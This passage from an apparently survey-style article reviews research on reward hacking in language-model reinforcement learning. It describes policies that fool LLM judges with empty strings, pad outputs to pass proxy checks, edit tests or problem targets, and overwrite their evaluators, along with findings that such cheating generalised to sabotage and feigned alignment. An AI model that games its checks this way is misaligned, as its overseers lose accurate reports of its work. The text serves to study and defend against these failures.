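where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, moving the policy further brings no more benefit and risks overoptimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles $\log M$, from 6.9 to 13.8, so it raises the ceiling by 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They used best-of-$n$ and a method that reweights the original policy's responses, so the rule still needs testing on policies trained with GRPO or PPO.

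Larger reward models are not always safer. *HARVE* (2026) gave eight open reward models pairs made up of a good response and one altered to exploit a weakness. Each model scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%. One model was right in only 21.4% of pairs on "hedge stripping" attacks. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones on most attack types. Gao and colleagues found that size helped when the reward models shared an architecture and training data, but other factors can outweigh size between different model families.

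### What happened to R1's helpfulness reward

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a case of reward hacking in a real training recipe (Supplementary B.5). When DeepSeek trained a policy on its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest benchmark, fell. DeepSeek's explanation is that the policy had learned to exploit biases in the reward model, producing responses that scored well but weren't what people would prefer, and that this harmed its complex reasoning.

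The plot fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Codeforces doesn't measure helpfulness, so responses could have become more helpful while the policy lost some coding ability through training on other things. Asking people to compare responses from early and late in the run would have distinguished the two explanations, but the supplement reports no such test.

R1's safety reward model may also have scored responses unlike those in its training data. DeepSeek trained both reward models on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens but set no length limit when using them. The safety model scored the full reasoning as well as the final summary, so its inputs could be much longer than any it was trained on.

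### Process reward models used as the reward

Policies have severely exploited process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of giving the whole response a single score. GRPO's standard form needs one number per response, so developers often combine the step scores by taking the lowest or multiplying them. Both methods favour short solutions. If every step scores 0.9, two steps multiply to 0.81 and five to 0.59. When the reward is the lowest step score, an extra step can lower it but never raise it.

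*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) compared this kind of reward with an answer check, using GRPO on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Training on the combined step scores raised those scores, but the share of correct answers stayed flat. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on GSM8K then fell from 71.11% to 31.16% in a run with the smaller model.

Agrawal and colleagues also found that process reward models separated right from wrong solutions fairly well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problem sets, where many correct solutions got low scores. Their method uses the answer check when a group contains both correct and wrong responses, and the process reward model only when every response is wrong. Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger. The process reward model can no longer override a correct answer,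 though it can still mislead the policy on those hardest prompts.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, gave the policy no answer check at all. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME problems with a process reward model as the only source of reward. The reward climbed above 0.9 out of 1, while accuracy stayed below 4%. The way in which the policy exploited the reward depended on the reward model:

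- Qwen's process reward model looks for the first error, so the reward was the lowest step score. The policy learned to write very little, which avoided errors by avoiding any real work.
- Skywork's model estimates the chance of success at each step, so the reward was the last step's score. The policy learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning.

About 43% of the gain in reward came from style and disappeared when the responses were rephrased. Before training, the same two families of reward models had seemed almost unaffected by style, since rephrasing ordinary solutions usually changed their scores by less than 0.1. The weakness probably didn't show up in that test because training produced responses unlike those ordinary solutions. The other 57% of the gain survived rephrasing, but most of it can't have come from correct answers either, because accuracy was below 4%.

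The accuracy is low partly because AIME problems are very hard for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. An answer check would have rejected nearly every response, so the policy would have learned little from it. The process reward model gave the policy plenty of feedback, but almost none of it helped the policy reach correct answers.

Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for meaningless text that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. A 100-token string raised the average score given by Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 0.24 to 0.95. The same attack failed on Qwen's model, but the policy still learned to exploit it during training. Resisting such an attack is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to train against.

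### Rules and language models as verifiers

Process reward models score reasoning, which is hard to judge. Comparing a final answer with a reference should be much easier for a language model. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on maths problems, using GRPO to train a Qwen2.5-7B base model. In one run, only a rule-based checker supplied the reward. In others, a language model rechecked each answer the rule had rejected, so that correct answers in unexpected formats could be accepted.

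| Verifier during training | Best average score on six maths benchmarks | Did the reward stay close to GPT-4o's verdicts? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 55.0% | Yes |
| Rule, then a 1.5-billion-parameter language model | 57.3% | Yes |
| Rule, then the same model fine-tuned to verify answers | 55.6% | No, it parted from them near step 450 |

Fine-tuning made the language model better at judging a fixed set of answers that the rule had rejected. It accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were right, up from 68%. But it did worse when used to train a policy. Near step 450, the reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy did not, and accuracy later collapsed. The policy had learned to output a single bracket or a long run of gibberish, either of which could pass as a correct answer. Such responses were presumably rare in the test set, so accuracy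 there was a poor guide to how the model would handle them.

GPT-4o is also a learned judge, but the policy's reward did not depend on GPT-4o's judgments, so training did not push the policy to learn GPT-4o's weaknesses. GPT-4o also agreed closely with human annotators on ordinary answers.

Huang and colleagues also found weaknesses in the untrained language model when they probed it, but the policy did not exploit them. They suggest that their policy was too weak to find these weaknesses, in which case a stronger one might. A third kind of verifier gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning first, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. So a learned verifier doesn't always get hacked, and its design can matter more than its accuracy on a fixed test.

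### What an answer check takes away

The case for using programs instead of learned reward models rests on three claims: a response's style cannot change a program's verdict, a program has no training data for the policy's outputs to drift away from, and answer checkers' mistakes are mostly rejections of correct answers.

For an answer check, the first claim is nearly true. The reward depends only on the extracted answer, so two responses that end in 77 get the same reward, however confident, long or polished they are. The answer's format can still affect the reward, and policies learn to adapt to it. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that learned to put answers in the box a checker required, and others that switched to Chinese because the checker rejected English. If the answers are correct, these habits recover rewards the policy should have received anyway, but they can make responses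 worse for an English-speaking reader.

The second claim is true of the program but not of its error rates. A program has no training data, and it gives the same answer the same grade at every step. But $a$ and $b$ are averages over the policy's outputs, so they can change while the code stays the same. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models, which could solve problems with more complicated answers. A test suite's false-positive rate can likewise rise if the policy writes more of the faulty programs that happen to pass.

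An answer check is harder to hack because a high reward requires a particular answer, which the policy isn't given. If the reference answer is 77, the policy can reach it only by solving the problem, by making errors that cancel, or by luck. With a reward model, many kinds of text can earn a high reward, and the policy needs to find only one kind whose scores are too high.

The third claim holds for maths answers but not for code, where tests more often err by accepting wrong solutions. False rejections do some harm, since correcting some of them produced a 2.3-point gain in Huang and colleagues' experiment, but they don't reward the policy for wrong answers.

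### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An answer check cannot distinguish sound reasoning from errors that cancel out, as in response D. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether this is a verifier error depends on what the designer wanted. The reward is right if only the answer matters, but D is a false positive if the reasoning matters too, as it does when a student will read it.

When a question has an open-ended numerical answer, faulty reasoning rarely reaches the right number, so sound reasoning still gets a higher reward on average. This protection is weaker when there are only a few possible answers. Suppose half of a large group of responses work through a question and the other half guess. The table shows the average advantage GRPO gives to each approach.

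| Question | Working is right | Guessing is right | Advantage of working | Advantage of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open numerical answer | 40% | About 0% | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Four options | 40% | 25% | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| Four options, with tempting wrong ones | 20% | 25% | −0.06 | +0.06 |

In the second row, the average reward is 0.325 and the standard deviation is 0.468, so working gets an advantage of $(0.40 - 0.325)/0.468 = 0.16$. Offering four options cuts that advantage by about two-thirds. In the last row, the wrong options match common mistakes, so a policy that reasons badly does worse than chance. GRPO then reinforces guessing, even though the verifier makes no mistakes in this row or the others.

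A group will also usually contain a lucky guess to reinforce. If all eight responses are random guesses at a four-option question, the chance that at least one is right is $1 - 0.75^8$, or 90%. Removing the options would fix this, but the checker would then have to match the answer in whatever form the policy wrote it, which brings back false rejections.

The check also covers only the property it tests. R1-Zero's reward ignored readability, for example, so its answer checks did not stop it from mixing languages. A policy can neglect such qualities without exploiting any bug. When the untested property is part of the task itself, a policy can hack the reward by ignoring that property, and policies have done so in practice.

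### Does RLVR eliminate reward hacking?

Some researchers make a much stronger claim for verifiers. According to Gupta and Joshi, a survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Gupta and Joshi also cite PRIME, a 2025 paper on process rewards, which calls exact answer matching unhackable.

These claims are close to true of the check itself, but less true of the task it is meant to measure. A compiler reliably determines whether a program compiles, but a program that compiles may still do the wrong thing. A proof checker can accept a valid proof of a badly translated statement. Exact matching rejects any answer that differs from the reference, but it accepts lucky guesses and rewards any mistake that is also in the reference.

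Two surveys dispute the strong claim on different grounds. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Wang and colleagues see RLVR's weakness as rewarding answers without checking the reasoning behind them. Gupta and Joshi's own survey emphasises wrong responses that the verifier accepts and the policy can learn to produce. They still consider resistance to hacking a sound reason to choose rule-based rewards. They add that replacing a rule with a learned judge is dangerous only if the policy can trigger the judge's false positives. This is consistent with the verifier that stayed accurate throughout Huang and colleagues' experiment.

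The experiments support a narrower claim that a rule-based check is much harder to exploit than many learned rewards on maths problems whose answers are hard to guess. The comparisons by Agrawal et al. and Huang et al. are the most direct evidence because both changed the reward but kept GRPO. However, both used policies of at most 7 billion parameters, and a stronger policy might exploit weaknesses in a rule that these policies did not.

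A developer may not notice when that happens, because the reward can rise while the policy gets worse. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of responses and 10% of those are wrong, so 54% of all responses are correct. Later it accepts 70%, but 30% of those are wrong. The reward has risen by 10 points, while the share of correct responses has fallen to 49%. If $p$ is the share of responses accepted and $q$ the share of those that are wrong, Moya and colleagues show that correctness falls whenever

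$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

The training record contains $p$ but not $q$. Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the prompts, responses and verdicts alone can reliably detect wrong responses that the verifier accepted, because the record would look the same if every accepted response were correct. Detecting them requires information from outside the verifier, such as a person's check on a sample of accepted responses or, in Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's verdicts.

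## How do policies exploit rewards that a program computes?

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the responses that the policy samples. A policy can therefore learn to exploit a flaw in a reward program only if it already produces the wrongly rewarded response sometimes, and if that response receives a higher reward than a real attempt at the task. These two conditions rarely hold together when the program checks open-ended numerical answers, but they do for many other programs.

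### When does a policy learn an exploit?

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested these conditions by planting flaws in an exact verifier. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In most runs, the altered verifier accepted every correct answer and any response with a chosen feature, called a *trigger*. The models started at about 20% accuracy and trained for 500 steps with DAPO, using four responses per problem. The table shows their accuracy on new problems after training, measured by the exact verifier.

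| Wrong responses that the verifier accepted | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random half | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Those within 10% of the correct answer | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Those containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Those containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did the least harm. With "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Once nearly every response contained the word and so earned full reward, the advantages were zero and accuracy stopped rising. With "python", the policy learned to write something that looked like a program and then invent the program's output. This replaced the working that had produced correct answers, and accuracy collapsed.

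To predict which outcome a trigger leads to, Egashira and colleagues define its *conditional advantage*. This is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from an exact verifier:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of responses containing trigger $t$ and $A^*$ is the exact verifier's advantage. Suppose half of a group is correct, so that correct responses get +1 and wrong ones −1. If only a quarter of the responses with the trigger are correct, its conditional advantage is $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$. They then trained dozens of models, each with a different short phrase as the trigger. Four of these runs show the pattern.

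| Trigger phrase | Share of responses containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that usually accompanied correct work led to a plateau. Of the two phrases that accompanied wrong answers, the more common one led to collapse, because the prompt contained it and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. The rarer one, "let me verify", gradually disappeared and did little damage. A trigger phrase is harmless if the policy never writes it. For example, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, and it learned as if the verifier had no flaw.

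The second condition is that using the trigger gets a higher average reward than trying to solve the problem. If responses with the trigger are always wrong but the verifier accepts them with probability $s$, and other responses are correct with probability $h$, this requires $s > h$. When the verifier accepted "python" every time, $s$ was 1, so correct responses could never get a higher average reward. When it accepted the word only half the time, the policy ignored the trigger and learned almost as fast as with the exact verifier. At 80%, learning was much slower, but the full collapse did not occur.

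Comparing $s$ and $h$ doesn't fully explain the results. Accuracy began at about 20%, so even the trigger that worked half the time should have earned more reward at first. That advantage would have disappeared once accuracy passed 50%, perhaps before the policy had learned to use the trigger often.

Moya and colleagues show mathematically how an exploit can speed up its own growth. Let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct responses, wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and rejected responses. As before, $p$ is the share of responses accepted and $q$ the share of those that are wrong. For a simple policy-gradient method and a verifier with no false negatives, the log-odds $z = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ change at the rate

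$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\Big[(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)^\top(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2\Big].$$

The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so an exploit that is already common reinforces itself. The first term is negative when learning to answer correctly also moves the policy away from the exploit. If the exploit is rare, the first term can outweigh the second, and the exploit then disappears, as "let me verify" did.

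A verifier's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of how much damage its errors do. In another test, Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. This halved the range of accepted errors but gave worse results than the full range, especially for OLMo. A one-sided tolerance rewards consistent over- or underestimates, and the policy can learn that bias.

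Occasional exact checks help, but how often they are needed depends on the exploit. Where training would have plateaued, using the exact verifier on every tenth step meant that progress was only delayed. Preventing collapse required the exact verifier on every second step. The policy usually kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work. The flawed verifier then gave every response the same reward, so only the steps with exact checks provided a learning signal.

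Moya and colleagues instead label a sample of accepted responses for correctness and use the labels to push the policy away from accepted errors. In their language-model experiment, correctness had been falling while reward rose, and the correction reversed that fall. Both remedies need a reliable way to judge correctness, which is easy to get for arithmetic but not for many other tasks.

### The program tests a proxy

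Some programs check for a property that usually accompanies success but can occur without it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles that describe a set of trains, label each one eastbound or westbound, and ask for the rule behind the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The verifier applies the response to the puzzle's trains and compares the resulting labels with the given ones. A response that merely lists the eastbound trains by name passes without stating a rule.

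Helff and colleagues catch such lists by renaming all the trains and cars and running the same response again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They gave each model 250 puzzles at each of four difficulty levels, and the table shows results for the hardest level.

| Model | Puzzles solved with a real rule | Puzzles passed only by listing (out of 250) |
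|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini got better at finding real rules but also produced lists more often. Some responses contained a list written to look like a rule. Of the two OLMo models, only OLMo-3.1, which had more reinforcement learning than OLMo-3, produced lists.

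Helff and colleagues conclude that this behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR. Their comparison of released models is weak evidence for that, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods in full and some RLVR-trained models produced no lists. Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier and the other with the renaming check. With the original verifier, the reward diverged from the score under renaming at about step 250, and the gap was 3.5 points on a 10-point scale by the end. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

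A program can rename the objects automatically, but renaming closes only this loophole. A response that described each eastbound train separately by its colours and shapes, without naming it, would still pass.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) scored every training response with both a flawed check and an exact one. Its policies explained the decisions of programs that allow or block an AI agent's actions. Each decision depends on up to ten features, such as the agent's role and the tool it wants to use. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so software can work out exactly which ones settle each decision.

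The flawed check tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, and ignored irrelevant extras. Suppose three features settle it. An explanation that cites only those three gets an exact score of 1. One that cites eight, including those three, still has a recall of 1, but its precision is 3/8, so its F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) is 0.55. The flawed check would give both full marks.

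The policy trained with the flawed check learned to pad its explanations, and the average number of cited features rose to 7.5 and 8.6 in two runs. After 150 steps, the flawed score was 0.940, but the exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised it to 0.871. A third reward checked only whether the policy named the right decision. The policy almost always did, so 137 of the 150 steps had no learning signal and explanations did not improve.

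Arunkumar and colleagues could predict these failures without training a policy. They gave each check pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The check that ignored padding preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time, and the decision-only check did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. Together with the direction of the errors and a short pilot run, these rates predicted which kind of failure would follow, but not its size. Padding lowered the exact score relative to the control by varying amounts in all ten replication runs, and only seven of the differences exceeded two standard errors. All the policies were small, with about 4 billion parameters.

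A formal proof can have the same flaw, because Lean's kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. If only a few statements are mistranslated, the policy can gain only on those problems. But a policy that also writes the statements could earn a reward on any problem by writing an easier statement and proving it, so a separate check must compare each statement with the original problem.

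### The tests are incomplete

A test suite checks the right property but on too few inputs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* shows that such gaps can be fairly harmless. The experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 250 Python tasks from MBPP. In half the runs, the model earned rewards by passing about three tests per task, while in the other half it had to pass about 105 automatically generated tests. After 400 steps, the models trained on the larger suites were only 0.20 points more accurate on new problems, and the confidence interval ruled out a lead above 0.75 points.

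GRPO did reward wrong programs. In 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the larger test suite, so all the positive advantage went to wrong programs. But wrong programs didn't become more common, even when training continued to 800 steps. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, and the wrong programs varied. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

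This may explain the contrast with the "python" trigger. The same habit earned a reward on every arithmetic problem, whereas exploiting a gap in one task's tests doesn't help the policy on the next task. The models trained on small test suites did show some sign of harm on new problems whose original tests were weak, ending 1.6 points behind. But five tasks accounted for 60% of that difference, and the other two model families did not clearly reproduce it. Results could differ for larger models or for tasks whose tests share a gap.

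Developers can find many of these gaps before training. The experiment drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the small suite but failed the large one. Across tasks, this count correlated at 0.80 with the share of wrongly rewarded programs during training. On tasks that this audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the large suite, compared with 2.1% on the rest. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of the false positives.

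*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses *fuzzing* for the same purpose, automatically generating many test responses to search for wrong ones that the verifier accepts. Finding none shows only that the verifier handled those responses correctly, and a policy may still produce wrong responses that were not tested and that the verifier accepts.

Larger software tasks leave more room for wrong solutions. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source projects, a model writes a patch and the project's tests check whether it works. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) asked language models to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug, then compared the patches' behavior with that of the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote such a patch for 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%), and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8% on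 average over three runs.

Those rates depend on what the attacking models saw and on what counts as an exploit. The models saw part of the reference fix, and without it Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. A valid fix can also behave differently from the reference. If we count only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, the rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. An earlier version of Rajan's paper reported a 28.6% rate for Sonnet 4, but on three of its 14 tasks the only passing "exploits" were the correct fix.

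A deliberate attack shows what the tests permit, but not how often models submit wrong patches when trying to solve the task. Rajan examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests and become training data for a coding model, all with patches that differed from the reference. A language model reviewed them and judged 6.9% to be wrong. Of 1,344 passing patches by leading models on another benchmark, DeepSWE, the review confirmed only 12 as wrong. Both figures are rough because no person checked the verdicts and the method could have missed errors.

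Repairing the tests is difficult. A new test must accept the reference fix and reject the wrong patch. In one of Rajan's experiments, a language model wrote new tests for eight exploitable tasks. A language-model judge reported that seven were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. A later procedure that required each test to meet both requirements produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the training data.

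Even careful repair of a benchmark can leave some tasks exploitable. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) started from 731 programming tasks and, according to Rajan, repaired or removed 480 of them in 404 hours of engineering work. Using Sonnet 5.5, Rajan still found confirmed exploits for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

### The policy can alter the checker

A coding agent often works in the same environment as the tests that determine its reward. If it can edit those tests, it can earn the reward without solving the task, and the same method may work on every task.

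*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of exploitation in a small environment. The policy must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 as $3 \times 5 + 7$. The problem is in one file and the test in another, and the policy can edit both. It earns the reward if the test passes, even if it has changed the numbers, the target or the test itself. A separate check, not used in training, measures how often the policy solves the original problem.

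Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight instruction-tuned models with GRPO. Only two, both small Qwen models, learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the real task. One of the two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, cheated in about 60% of its final responses, always by changing the target to a number it could reach rather than altering the test.

They then fine-tuned models on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before the reinforcement learning. As is common, they kept only the solutions that passed the test, which left 15,599. But about 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. After the fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, some had begun to cheat regularly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to cheat without the fine-tuning, cheated in more than 96% of responses in the final evaluation.

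The result shows that training can find an exploit even when the policy rarely produces it. A few examples made the exploit possible, and reinforcement learning made it common. The examples also affected the form of the exploit, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always replaced the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained without the examples, changed the problem. The outcome also depended on the model, as Llama-3.1-8B saw the same examples and almost never cheated.

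In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of cheating examples while keeping the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples. With 5% cheating examples, Qwen2.5-3B ended up cheating in about 19% of responses. With 10% or 20%, it cheated in roughly half.

Gupta and Joshi report that filtering the fine-tuning data by whether each solution solves the original problem removes the inherited cheating. Filtering by the test instead would keep the solutions that pass it by cheating. The exact check against the original problem has to run only once on each example, so it may be practical even when it would be too slow to run on every response during training. Filtering doesn't help with the two models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone.

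*Right in the Right Way* (2026) added a second reward, learned from demonstrations, to the test-based reward in the same environment. Although 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating, the policy rarely cheated and came close to the accuracy of one trained on the true reward. According to the paper, this works only when the demonstrations contain the desired behaviour. The added reward is also a learned judge, and a longer run might expose its weaknesses.

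A fall in cheating during training may not last. Gupta and Joshi describe *From Rebound to Remedy*, a 2026 study by Wu and Tang in which the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. Its early attempts failed and it went back to solving the tasks, but later attempts succeeded, most readily when the policy received little reward for real solutions. By the end, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was cheating in 99.9% of its responses, and only 1.2% of its programs were correct on a set of LeetCode problems.

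To counter this, Wu and Tang found a pattern in the model's activations that became stronger when the model took shortcuts. During training, they reduced the advantage of responses that showed the pattern strongly. Cheating fell to 24.9%, and accuracy rose to 12.0%. Suppressing the pattern only while the model was generating responses left cheating at 72.3%. The method needs access to the model's activations, and Wu and Tang tested it on only one kind of exploit.

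Hardening the environment deals with the problem more directly, by taking away the policy's ability to affect its own evaluation. The makers of *SWE-Bench Pro V2* made three such changes:

- The verifier undoes any changes to the tests before it runs them. Previously, the instructions had only asked the model not to edit them.
- The makers removed the project's version history, which could contain the correct fix.
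- They blocked network access while the model works. A frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those held up when GitHub was blocked.

For another set of agent tasks, Gupta and Joshi report that hardening the graders reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the real success rate. But developers have to find the exploitable flaws in each environment separately, and they can miss some. On one task in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.1, Rajan's attacking model got a Lean proof accepted by disabling the kernel's check on it.

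### What happens outside the training task?

A policy that learns to cheat in one environment may also cheat in others. Khalifa and colleagues tested their *Countdown-Code* models on HumanEval and LeetCode problems, which were not used in the reinforcement learning. Each problem had a few visible tests and some hidden ones. Models that had learned to cheat on the number game also wrote solutions designed to pass the visible tests that would fail on other inputs. GPT-5 nano, a small language model, identified the cheating, so the measurement depends partly on its judgement.

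In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real models. Once the model learned to cheat there, it also behaved badly in unrelated situations. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage code. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-style tests, but the problems remained in tasks where it acted as an agent.

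The effect seems to depend on the model treating the exploit as cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues tried *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to exploit the reward, but its bad behaviour elsewhere largely disappeared.

If that explanation is right, weak tests like MBPP's may carry less of this risk. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* notes that the wrongly rewarded programs in its experiment looked like sincere attempts with bugs, not cheating, although the experiment did not test for wider effects. It also describes a study by Beigi and colleagues in which training on the true reward cut the cheating rate to 3%, but the model kept the ability to cheat.

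## What can check an answer when a rule cannot?

Many questions have a right answer that a program can't reliably recognise. If the reference answer to a physics question is "the force is halved", a response that ends with "it falls to 50% of its original value" is correct but shares almost no words with the reference. Even short answers can mean the same thing in different words, as in Huang and colleagues' example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Because of such mismatches, rule-based checkers accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers in general science, a far smaller share than in maths.

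When a checker accepts fewer correct answers, GRPO has more groups with nothing to reinforce. Suppose the policy solves a question 25% of the time and writes eight responses. With a perfect verifier, 10% of groups contain no accepted response. That rises to 13% if the checker accepts 90% of correct answers, and to 37% if it accepts 47%, as one popular checker did on a science dataset that Huang and colleagues tested. These figures assume that the checker's mistakes are independent, so they understate the problem if the mistakes cluster on particular questions.

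### A language model that compares answers

The usual replacement is a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the response, and decides whether the response's answer matches the reference. The simplest version is a general-purpose model with a careful prompt. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) used a prompt that tells the judge to compare only the final answers, ignore differences in formatting, and output NO if the response is unclear or incomplete. The reward is 1 for YES and 0 for NO.

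Developers also train smaller models to check answers, which cost less to run. Multi-sub RM, a 7-billion-parameter model, learned from 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a yes-or-no label. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 produced the labels, so the smaller model could repeat its mistakes. General-Reasoner, a project that extends reinforcement learning beyond maths, uses a verifier with only 1.5 billion parameters. The verifier is prompted not to solve the question itself, and it writes out some reasoning before its decision. xVerify, which comes in several sizes, gives its verdict directly.

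Such training helps on ordinary answers. Huang and colleagues tested verifiers on maths answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted. General-Reasoner's verifier accepted 86% of the correct ones, the 3-billion-parameter xVerify 78%, and Qwen2.5-7B, without such training, 51%. When either trained verifier accepted an answer, it was right about 90% of the time. These results may not carry over to other tests. On VerifyBench, a benchmark with several types of answer, Zhao and colleagues found that General-Reasoner's verifier was right only 68% of the time, compared with 95% for Multi-sub RM.

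Unlike rule-based checkers, language models accept wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. $J$ was therefore about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. The language model's errors are also more dangerous than random ones because the policy can learn to cause them.

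### Responses that contain no answer

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method than GRPO, and using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to compare each response with the reference answer. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the trained model was then given 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of its responses consisted only of "Thought Process:", and nearly all the rest were similar openers. The judge rated about 90% of these empty responses correct.

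They then tested a range of judges on ten such strings, including a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." None of the strings contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for any string and benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
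| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Reasoner's verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |

The averages don't show how much a judge's weakness varies from string to string. On MATH, General-Reasoner's verifier accepted a blank space for 66.8% of questions but the word "Solution" for only 0.6%. A policy can exploit a judge with a single string that works, so the last column is a better guide to the risk in training than the averages. These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

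Larger judges are not reliably safer. Among Qwen2.5 models, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models combined low false-positive rates with good accuracy, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models were easier to fool. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large model tends to solve the question itself, then outputs YES because its own answer matches the reference, without properly checking the response.

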